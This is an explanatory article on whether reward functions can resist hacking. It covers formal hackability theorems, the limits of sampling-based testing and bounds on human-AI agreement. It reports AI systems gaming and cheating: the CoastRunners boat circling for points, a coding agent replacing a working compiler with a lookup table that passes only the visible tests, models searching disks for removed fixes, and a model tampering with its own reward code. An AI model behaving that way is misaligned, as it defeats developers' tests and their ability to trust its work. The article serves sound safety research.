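# Whether any reward function can be robust to hacking, and how to test safety-critical cases

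## Reward functions, proxies and what it would mean to be unhackable

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent may take in each situation. Designers choose this function so that a high total should mean the agent has done the job well. But they seldom manage to specify everything they want, so an agent can collect a lot of reward while doing the job badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Whether any reward function could be robust to hacking is partly a mathematical question and partly one of testing, and the answer depends on what "robust" means.

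### From rewards to behaviour

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The agent receives a reward at every step, r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return is the discounted sum of these rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return, and training searches for policies with high value.

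The value also splits into two parts. Let F(s, a) be the policy's visit count for state s and action a, meaning how often, on average, the agent will take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Then J(π) is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) builds the first formal definition of reward hacking on this identity. Because F contains all the information about the agent's behaviour and R all the information about the designers' wishes, changing the reward function for a given policy changes only the weights on the visit counts.

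Designers can write R exactly for a few tasks. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where R is 1 for each winning position, −1 for each losing position and 0 for all others. Nobody has such a rule for a helpful answer or sound software, so the companies that train language models have to get their rewards in other ways.

Some reward functions are learned from human feedback. People look at two attempts at a task and pick the better one. Developers then fit a model, usually a neural network, that assigns rewards to attempts. They assume that a person will choose attempt A over attempt B with probability σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives A a chance of about 88%. Developers adjust the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well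 as possible, then use its output as the reward in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Coding models get much of their reward from automatic checks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers take a snapshot of a real software repository from before a bug was fixed, give the model the bug report, and run hidden tests on the code it returns. The model is rewarded if the code passes. This method scales because no human has to judge the code.

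### A boat and a compiler

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early failure, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its score averaged 20% above that of human players. The learning itself had worked but, as DeepMind (2020) explained, the points for targets had changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going round in circles.

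Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a modern counterpart in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests, and held back a second set of tests that combine the same features the way a real user would. One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and produced a program that looks up its input in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent chose the table because it selected candidates by their score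 on the visible tests.

### True reward, proxy reward and hacking

Both cases involve a true reward, the function that would capture what the designers want, which they almost never write out in full. They use an imperfect proxy reward in its place (the game score, the visible tests). Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The change of compilers fits this definition exactly if the held-out tests stand for the true reward. Most of the failures Zhao and colleagues count are milder. One database program handled each kind of query alone but not in combination, and passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. That is a large gap between proxy and true reward, but it is not by itself evidence that a better program lost out to a worse one.

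What counts as hacking also depends on what the true reward includes. Nearly every coding model that Gui tested on hard problems searched for the official fix, in the repository's history or elsewhere on the disk, although Gui had removed it. If a model had found the fix, its patch would have been correct, and a user who wanted only working software would have lost nothing, but a developer who wanted the model to learn debugging would have rewarded the wrong behavior. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that tests can verify that a patch passes, but not that legitimate engineering produced it.

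Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The robot ordinarily cleans more when it uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use was correlated with cleaning in the methods the designer had seen, but strong optimisation led the robot beyond those methods.

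Amodei and colleagues also argued early on that hacks become more likely as agents and environments grow more complex, much as bugs become more likely in longer programs. The SpecBench results support the claim about environments. The gap between visible and held-out scores, measured at its 90th percentile, widens by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though the relation is loose. However, stronger models in SpecBench showed smaller gaps than weaker ones, although none reached zero. This need not contradict Amodei and colleagues, who were arguing about whether a usable hack exists, not whether an agent uses it. Current models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheats at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic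 Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with six frontier models in which 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance.

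### Tampering with the reward itself

The boat didn't change how the game computed its score, but another agent might. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. The lookup-table compiler was gaming, because the tests ran as written; editing the test files would have been tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess tampers with an input if it closes its eyes. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), also lists feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the people whose judgements train a learned reward.

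Designers may not be able to rule out tampering altogether. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to exist somewhere physical, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions can tamper with it. This is true even if the reward function is written perfectly, because it still has to run on hardware.

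Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares reward tampering to an employee breaking into the payroll system and adding a zero to their monthly salary. It also reports an early demonstration in which researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that invited cheating, from echoing a user's politics to falsifying a checklist. They then gave the model access to a version of its own code. It tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without that training never tried to in 100,000. The setting was artificial and the behaviour was rare, but the researchers had not trained the model to tamper.

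Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They point out that the border between tampering and other reward hacking is vague, because if the state description includes the sensors' condition, a reward function can in principle penalise interference with them like any other act.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Calling a proxy reward robust may mean that it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), and unhackable otherwise. Ties do not count as reversals. If a proxy is unhackable, no training step that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

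People who call a reward function unhackable may be referring only to the end result of optimization, meaning that a policy that maximizes the proxy has a true value within some tolerance ε of the best achievable. Or they may mean that the reward is correct in every state that matters. Checking this involves identifying the states in which a mistake would do harm and comparing the proxy with the true reward in each, without considering policies.

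A toy example from Skalse and colleagues shows that a proxy can agree with the true reward about the best policy and still misrank others. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each of its eight policies is a list of rooms to clean. The true rewards for the rooms are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning everything is the best policy under both, so full optimisation of the proxy does no harm. But the proxy gives 2 for the attic plus bedroom and 1 for the kitchen alone, while the true rewards are 2.5 and 3. A robot that switches during training from the kitchen to the other two rooms raises its proxy score but lowers its true reward. This would not matter if training always reached the optimum. Skalse and colleagues consider the whole ranking of policies because they think one cannot count on that, since reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal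 policies.

Now let every room be worth 1 in truth, and let the proxy leave out the kitchen: 1, 1, 0. This pair is unhackable. Whenever two plans differ in proxy reward they differ by at least 1, and the kitchen, being worth 1, can cancel that difference but never outweigh it. The proxy is still plainly wrong about the kitchen. A robot that never goes in there earns the maximum proxy reward and only 2 of the 3 points of true reward, so a designer who tolerates a loss of half a point would have to reject this proxy. A reward function that gives the same number to everything is unhackable too. It reverses no ranking because it makes none, and it is useless for training. (The kitchen example also relies on the robot's having only eight policies. If it may clean each room with some probability, the pair becomes hackable, an instance of a general theorem that Skalse and colleagues prove.)

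A proxy reward that is correct in most states can still lead an agent to the worst possible policy. Van Roy has an example with three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward, say 20. The agent can stay on the stepping stone or move on to the goal, and after the goal it returns to the common state. Suppose its chance of moving from the common state to the stepping stone is 1 in 100 at each step. An agent that always heads for the goal then completes a loop about every 102 steps and averages a reward of about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy is right about the common state and the goal but gives the stepping stone +1, perhaps because the designer noticed that it leads to the goal. Staying on the stepping stone forever gives a proxy reward of 1 per step, while the loop averages about 0.21. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore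 stays on the stepping stone, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

A designer listing the states that matter could easily have left out the stepping stone, since it is only a place to pass through. Van Roy describes a real case of the same mistake in the game Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers learned a reward from human choices between stretches of play. People favoured those that made progress up a ladder towards a key, and the agent climbed to the top and stalled.

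Whether a reward function can be robust to hacking depends on what "robust" means. If it means that the proxy never reverses the ranking of any two policies, the answer is almost always no, by the theorem just mentioned. If it means that the loss is bounded, the answer depends on the task, the tolerance and how hard the agent optimises, and it is sometimes yes. If it means that the reward is correct in every state that matters, the answer depends on how many such states there are and whether anyone can check them, which is the subject of Aran Nayebi's 2026 argument from limited sampling.

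Evidence that a reward function is unhackable in one sense is easy to mistake for evidence that it is unhackable in another. Zhao and colleagues' reference compiler passed every visible test, so a developer checking those tests one by one would have found nothing to correct. The proxy still ranked the lookup table above the real compiler, and choosing by the proxy lowered the score on the held-out tests by at least 43 percentage points.

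## Why two different reward functions almost always disagree somewhere

Codex's lookup table scored higher than a genuine compiler on the visible tests but lower on the held-out ones. One such reversal is enough to make a proxy hackable, and Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy allows at least one. Their proof is geometric and doesn't depend on the task. If an agent can vary how likely it is to take each action, two reward functions either rank all policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one of them gives every policy the same value.

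### Value is linear in visit counts

Two reward functions are hackable only if the set of policies considered contains a pair that they rank in opposite orders. The value of a policy π is the sum of its visit counts F(π) weighted by the reward R, or J(π) = ⟨R, F(π)⟩.

This formula makes value linear in the visit counts. If one policy's visit counts lie halfway between those of two others, its value lies halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function.

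Because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of states, scoring states more coarsely can reverse the ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a bell-shaped true reward and a step-shaped proxy, but three states are enough to show it. Suppose states A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and a pass/fail proxy scores them 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never reverses the true order of any two states, though it scores B and C the same. Now suppose an agent at B can either stay there or take a gamble that leads to A or C with equal chance. Staying has a reward of 1 under both functions, but the gamble averages 2 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy.

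### The proof in pictures

In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, |S| × (|A| − 1) numbers describe a policy, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Skalse and colleagues require the set of policies to contain an open subset, which means that some policy in the set stays in it when its probabilities all move slightly, up or down. Such a policy takes every action some of the time. Its visit counts determine it completely, because dividing the count for an action in a state by the total count for that state gives the action's probability. So if the policies in the set can vary in every direction, their visit counts can too.

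From that policy's visit counts, each reward function has one direction in which value rises fastest, and because value is linear, this direction is the same everywhere. Let r₁ and r₂ be arrows of length 1 in these two directions, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step from those visit counts in the direction r₁ − r₂ changes the first value in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the second in proportion to cos θ − 1. Unless θ is zero, the first value rises and the second falls, so the policies at the two ends of the step are a reversed pair. If θ is zero, the two reward functions agree about every step, anywhere in the space, and rank all policies alike.

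Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if a set of policies contains an open subset, and two reward functions are unhackable on that set, then either both rank the policies the same way or at least one rates them all equally. This holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions, however the environment behaves.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same angle to measure the distance between reward functions, and shows that it is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. When the angle is small, the theorem may matter little. If the visit counts take a small step in a random direction, the two values move in opposite directions with probability θ divided by 180 degrees. At an angle of one degree, the proxy is still hackable, but the values move in opposite directions on only one such step in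 180 on average.

Different reward functions can rank policies the same way. Doubling every reward or adding a constant to each leaves the ranking unchanged. So does potential shaping, in which a designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence. In effect, the agent loses any bonus for reaching a state when it leaves, so a boat that circled through the same three targets would gain nothing from these bonuses.

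### Good policies and nearly deterministic ones

Corollary 1 applies the theorem to the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions by the current state and ignore the past. A shorter argument works for agents that can also remember the past. If two reward functions never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value under each reward function rises linearly from minimum to maximum. Any other policy therefore matches the mixture at some λ under the first reward function and at some λ under the second. If these two λs differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would be better than that policy under one reward function and worse under the other. The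 two λs must therefore be equal, so both reward functions rank all policies the same way. This argument fails for stationary policies because the agent cannot remember the toss. In a hallway, tossing once at the start sends the agent all the way left or all the way right, while tossing again at every step leaves it wandering in the middle. Skalse and colleagues therefore needed the geometric proof.

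Reversed pairs also occur among policies that a sensible training method could produce. Corollary 2 shows this for two sets of policies. The first contains the policies whose value is within some ε of the best achievable. Value changes gradually as probabilities change, so a policy close enough to the best one can vary a little in every direction and stay within ε. The second contains nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action in each state with probability at least 99%. The remaining 1% can still vary. Both sets therefore contain an open subset, however small, and the theorem applies to them.

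When the proxy and the true reward rank two good policies in opposite orders, the amount of true reward that can be lost depends on which function defines "good". If both policies are within ε of the best by the true reward, switching between them loses at most ε. But training selects policies by the proxy, and two policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy can have very different true rewards.

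### The cleaning robot with and without chance

The cleaning robot makes this concrete. Take again the proxy that leaves out the kitchen when every room is worth 1, which is unhackable as long as the robot has only its eight fixed plans. Now let it clean a room with some probability:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen for certain, attic with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

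A robot that switches from the second policy to the first gains 0.1 in proxy reward and loses 0.9 in true reward. If the second policy cleans the attic with probability 0.999, the switch gains only 0.001 and loses 0.999. With fixed plans, proxy reward could only increase by whole rooms. With random policies, the robot can gain an arbitrarily small amount of proxy reward by leaving the kitchen uncleaned.

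Even without chance, a small change in the values can make an unhackable pair hackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way. If the proxy counts all three rooms equally and the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the pair is unhackable. It stays unhackable until the true value of the kitchen exceeds 2.5, the value of the other two rooms together. Skalse and colleagues' intuition is that a proxy may omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any detail it includes. They find no simpler test than comparing every pair of room sets, and a designer who could do that would already know the true value of every room.

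### Finite sets of policies

The eight plans are an instance of Theorem 2, which concerns finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward on such a set, there is a proxy that is unhackable with respect to it, does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, and still ranks some of them. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward R gradually into its opposite, −R. Every preference between policies reverses along the way, and each must pass through a tie before it does. The proxy is the reward at the first tie, where at least one preference has disappeared but none has reversed.

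Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, point out a small gap in the published theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. In the simplest case, with two policies, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking, or tie them, which leaves nothing ranked. The same happens with any number of policies on a line, because the change in value along the line determines how every pair compares. The gradual change from R to −R then has to pass through a point where all the policies tie. The corrected theorem requires at least three policies whose visit counts do not lie on a line, a condition that almost any real task meets.

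Theorem 2 gives designers little practical help, though. Its construction starts from the true reward and removes a distinction between policies, so a designer must already have the true reward that the proxy was supposed to replace. The theorem doesn't show that the proxies people actually write are unhackable. Designers also can't remove whichever distinctions they like. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies, and any reward function that ties three of them also ties the fourth.

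Modern agents also don't choose from a short list of fixed plans. A language model samples each word from a probability distribution, and training adjusts those probabilities in small steps. Computers store the probabilities with finite precision, so a model can represent only finitely many policies, and Theorem 1 does not strictly apply. But the cleaning robot's proxy fails as soon as a single probability can be 0.9. On a very fine grid of policies, the proxies that Theorem 2 guarantees may be almost indistinguishable from the true reward.

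### When the simulator is wrong instead of the reward

An agent can also go wrong with a perfect reward function if it learned in an inaccurate simulation. Developers often train agents inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action, because real experience is slow or expensive to collect. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a world model exploitable if one policy scores strictly higher than another in the model but strictly lower in the real environment.

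The proof for two reward functions relies on each policy having one set of visit counts, in which both values are linear. Two simulators give the same policy two different sets of visit counts, so the values are no longer linear functions on the same space and the proof does not carry over directly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore work with the policy's probabilities. Value is a ratio of polynomials in these probabilities, and each simulator gives a direction of steepest increase at each policy. If the two directions differ anywhere in an open set of policies, a small step raises one value and lowers the other, as before. If they coincide throughout the set, they must coincide everywhere because such ratios are smooth, and the simulators rank all policies alike. So on any set of policies with an open subset, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives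 them all the same value. The theorem about reward functions follows as a special case.

Theorem 2 has no general counterpart for world models when the set of policies is finite. Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a task with three policies. Whatever the simulator predicts, the first policy collects the reward at every step, the second never does, and the third falls in between. Every simulator therefore ranks the three correctly, and none differs from the truth merely by tying two of them. The researchers know of no simple condition a developer could use to determine when a finite set is safe.

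Researchers saw agents exploit world models well before anyone had a theorem about it. For *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that early agents found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some runs. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such policies usually lead the agent into states unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong.

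*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy for a ten-player battle game that learned only from long simulated games and then won 70.2% of real games on one of the two sides. In the same project, agents also learned to stop fighting, a form of exploitation that no measurement inside the simulator revealed. As they did, their kills, deaths and wins in the real game all fell. Accurate predictions from one step to the next are not enough to prevent such exploitation. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates in several robot simulators with those in a reference simulator. Two of the learned models overestimated success, most of all for the weakest policies, which made bad policies look closer to good ones than they were.

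### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

Since some reversal is almost unavoidable, Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask when the reversals must be small. They call a world model ε-exploitable if it prefers one policy by more than ε while the real environment prefers the other by more than ε. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let m be the model's largest error, meaning the most probability it puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count for much. No ε-exploitation is possible as long as this horizon is at most

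H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/m)].

Suppose the model never misplaces more than 1% of the probability (m = 1%) and the designer accepts ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step. Then the longest safe horizon, H, is 11 effective steps. Over that horizon, a 1% error can change the value of any policy by at most 1. The model can reverse the true ranking of two policies, with a gap of more than 1 in both rankings, only if it misjudges at least one policy by more than 1. Planning ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. With m at 0.01%, for example, H is 101. This follows from a rougher rule given by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, that a horizon is safe if it is below the square root of ε/m. They also describe a two-state task that fails at any horizon longer than H, so the exact formula cannot be improved without further assumptions.

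The definition leaves out lopsided reversals, in which the model slightly prefers a policy that is much worse in reality. This omission is not serious within the safe horizon, because the model misjudges each policy by at most ε there. A switch that looks like an improvement can therefore reduce the agent's actual return by at most 2ε. The difficulty in practice is m, which is a worst case over every state and action. If the model is completely wrong in even one state, m is 1 and H drops to 2. Developers usually know a model's average error on data like its training data, but that average may be a poor guide to its error in the states an agent will seek out.

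Engineers already shorten the horizon for similar reasons. *WoVR* (2026) reports that in long simulated robot runs, errors build up early and can end in a false signal of success, which training then rewards. To reduce this, it starts many simulated runs close to the decisive moments of a task, so the model has fewer steps in which to make errors.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It treats low proxy reward with high true reward the same as high proxy reward with low true reward. Suppose a robot's proxy reward is for washing dishes, and the true reward covers everything people care about. Some conceivable policy solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, so the pair is hackable. Nobody needs to worry that a robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues do worry about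 simple policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, because an agent may learn one early, earn its designers' trust, and abandon it later in training.

The definition also doesn't account for the size of the loss, so a tiny reversal counts as much as a catastrophic one. Under a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a reasonable proxy is hackable only if maximising it yields less true reward than some reference policy does.

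The theorem establishes that a bad step exists, but training may never take it. Suppose the cleaning robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, and its policy always changes in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It cleans the attic and the bedroom more and more often but still cleans the kitchen half the time, because the proxy does not depend on the kitchen. Its true reward rises from 1.5 to 2.5 without ever falling, even though the pair of reward functions is hackable.

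Now suppose the robot has time for only two rooms a day on average, and the kitchen's true value is 3. It starts by cleaning the kitchen on half of all days and each of the other rooms on a quarter of them, for a true reward of 2. It has time to spare at first, so it cleans the attic and bedroom more often, which raises the true reward to 3. Once its time is full, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up the kitchen, and the true reward falls back to 2. Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law in much the same way. Optimizing a proxy at less than a right angle to the true reward usually increases the true reward at first, and the trouble starts when limits on what the agent can do force it to change direction.

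They also simulated 30,400 cases with small environments and randomly generated rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. By the theorem, every proxy in these tests that ranked policies differently from the true reward was hackable. The 19.3% rate may not hold for real systems, because designers don't choose proxies at random and real environments are much larger. But the result shows that hackability alone doesn't reliably predict what training will do.

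Language models show the same gap between the loopholes that exist and the ones that get found. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems and used other language models to judge its answers. Some judges were easy to fool, and one accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems. Yet the model almost never produced such junk by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matching any of the 14 known junk patterns. In three runs against the judge that was easiest to fool, the model never learned to exploit it.

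Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only after planting the junk in the model's earlier training data. The best predictor of which pattern the model would exploit first was how often it already produced the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. This product correctly predicted the pattern in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in 6. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where accepted junk is often the only success among several attempts and so has a large effect on training. The experiment covers one small model and known patterns, and a more capable model might produce junk that nobody has listed. It does show that inspecting the judge alone isn't enough to predict which flaw will matter.

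Skalse and colleagues write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim of hackability, but the conclusion about safety needs a further premise about which policies training will reach. They acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does rule out proving a proxy safe from its design alone, without any knowledge of how the agent will train.

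Even when a developer knows how a model will be trained, how soon hacking becomes common may depend a good deal on chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems in environments with known loopholes, and noted the point in training when at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more at the outset did not always reach that point sooner. The timing changed with the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems, and it varied even between runs with the same settings. A better order for the same problems allowed 96.6% more training before that point. A developer who sees no hacking in one run therefore has only weak evidence about the next, even with the same model and the same tests.

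## Why limited sampling misses rare and dangerous states

If an agent can vary its behaviour freely, Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Designers could aim for this by checking and correcting the proxy in every state where it might be wrong, but they can check only a sample of states. A random sample will usually miss rare states, including those where a mistake would be disastrous.

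### What a clean test record is worth

If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers try it in n situations picked at random from ordinary use, all n tests go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the system fails once in a million uses and the testers run 100,000 tests, this chance is about 9.5%. They will probably find no failures, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, they would need about 3 million tests.

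If 100,000 tests reveal no failures, the testers can be fairly confident that the system fails fewer than 3 times per 100,000 uses, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in those tests at least 95% of the time. But a rate just below 3 in 100,000 would still mean almost 30,000 failures in a billion uses.

Fixing the faults that testing finds may not help much either. Imagine a system with 1,000 separate faults, each of which causes a failure once in a million uses. The system fails about once in a thousand uses, so 100,000 tests would produce about 100 failures, from about 95 different faults. If the developers fixed all 95, the failure rate would fall by less than a tenth. The remaining 905 faults would cause about 905,000 failures in a billion uses.

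### Alignment as reaching agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) places this sampling problem within a general model of alignment. In the model, people and AI systems with different beliefs exchange messages to try to reach nearly the same assessment of each objective. Nayebi examines how much they have to exchange.

There are N agents, both people and machines, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has a finite set of D states and a function f that gives every state a number between 0 and 1. For a language model, a state might be a user's prompt and everything the model did in response, including its use of tools. If a state consists of the answers to 30 yes/no questions, D is about a billion, and each further question doubles it.

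Every agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives the states before learning anything about the case. The distance between two priors, ν, is the total of how much they differ on each state. If one agent thinks two states equally likely and another gives them 60% and 40%, ν is 0.2. Each agent also has private information, which narrows the possibilities to a group of states that it can't tell apart. The agents take turns sending their current expectation of f. An agent that receives a message rules out any state in which the sender would have sent a different number.

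For example, suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder. Deleting it is fine (f = 1) if a backup exists and nobody is using the folder, and a mistake (f = 0) otherwise. The developer knows whether there is a backup, the agent knows whether anyone is using the folder, and both consider the four combinations equally likely. Suppose there is a backup and the folder is not in use. The developer's expectation of f is 0.5, because the folder may be in use. When the developer sends this number, the agent can infer that a backup exists, because the developer would otherwise have sent 0. The agent's expectation rises to 1, and when it sends that number, the developer's also rises to 1, so they agree exactly after two messages.

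Nayebi requires only approximate agreement. For every objective and every pair of agents, the agents' final expectations must differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, any two agents' expectations must end up within 0.05 of each other more than 99% of the time.

The developer and the coding agent agreed easily because they had the same prior. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if rational people have a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such people can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that does not depend on D, as Nayebi (2025) notes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, the extended version of the paper. Nayebi does not assume a common prior, so two agents can have the same information and still disagree.

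Otherwise, the model's assumptions deliberately favor the agents. In its basic form, the agents are rational and cooperative, have unlimited computing power, and receive every message intact. Real people and AI systems are not like that, but Nayebi reasons that any task requiring too many resources from ideal agents will require at least as many from real ones.

### The price of agreement

Proposition 1 covers every possible way of communicating. For some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

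M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The cost grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the square of the number of agents, because every pair has to agree. Greater precision is cheap, since halving ε adds only one bit per objective and pair, up to a constant factor. Nayebi considers M the more serious problem in practice. People mostly need AI systems to agree with them, not with each other, and without that requirement the cost would grow with N instead of N². M could be enormous if people insisted on a separate objective for each state.

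The number of states doesn't appear in Proposition 1. It comes in with Proposition 3, which concerns a narrower class of protocols, meaning rules for who sends what and when. In this class, the agents first work out a common prior, using consistency conditions that Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet discovered, and then use it to reach agreement. Each bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, moving from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes at least 10 bits. The agents' private information must also link all the states in a particular way, with exactly one chain of states connecting any two. Under these conditions, the worst case requires at least on the order of

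M × N² × [D × ν + log(1/ε)]

bits.

Suppose one person and one AI system have a single objective that depends on 30 yes/no questions. If ν is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the log term adds about 27 bits and the term with D adds about 2 billion, ignoring the constant factor. Two computers could easily exchange that much, but a person choosing the better of two answers supplies at most one bit per choice. The term with D is small if the priors are close. When ν is at most 1/D, it adds at most one bit per objective and pair, regardless of the number of states.

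Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible in the end. With a suitable protocol, the agents need at most on the order of

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

messages. The first term is the cost of reaching a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, some agent will learn something new within about N messages, and its group of possible states will shrink. This can happen at most D − 1 times for each of the N agents, so about N² × D messages are enough for one objective. The second term is the cost of agreeing once they have a common prior, and comes from Aaronson's work.

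The same bound holds if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low", which takes two bits. For priors a fixed distance apart, the upper and lower bounds therefore both grow in proportion to D. They still differ by the second term. With two agents, one objective, and ε and δ both at 0.1, that term is about 1.3 million messages, which is more than the first term until D exceeds 320,000.

### A needle in a haystack

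Real agents have limited computing power and cannot inspect one another's beliefs. Nayebi therefore also considers agents that can only evaluate f in a given state and draw random samples from any agent's prior. Before sending anything, each agent uses samples to simulate how the conversation might go. The simulation branches at every message, so its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. When ε is 0.5, each step must have at least 80 branches, which makes about 10¹⁹ after ten steps.

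In Nayebi's example with two agents, one objective, a common prior and very loose tolerances, the number of operations has about 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has 80. This operation count comes from an upper bound on how long one particular method might take, and does not rule out a much faster one.

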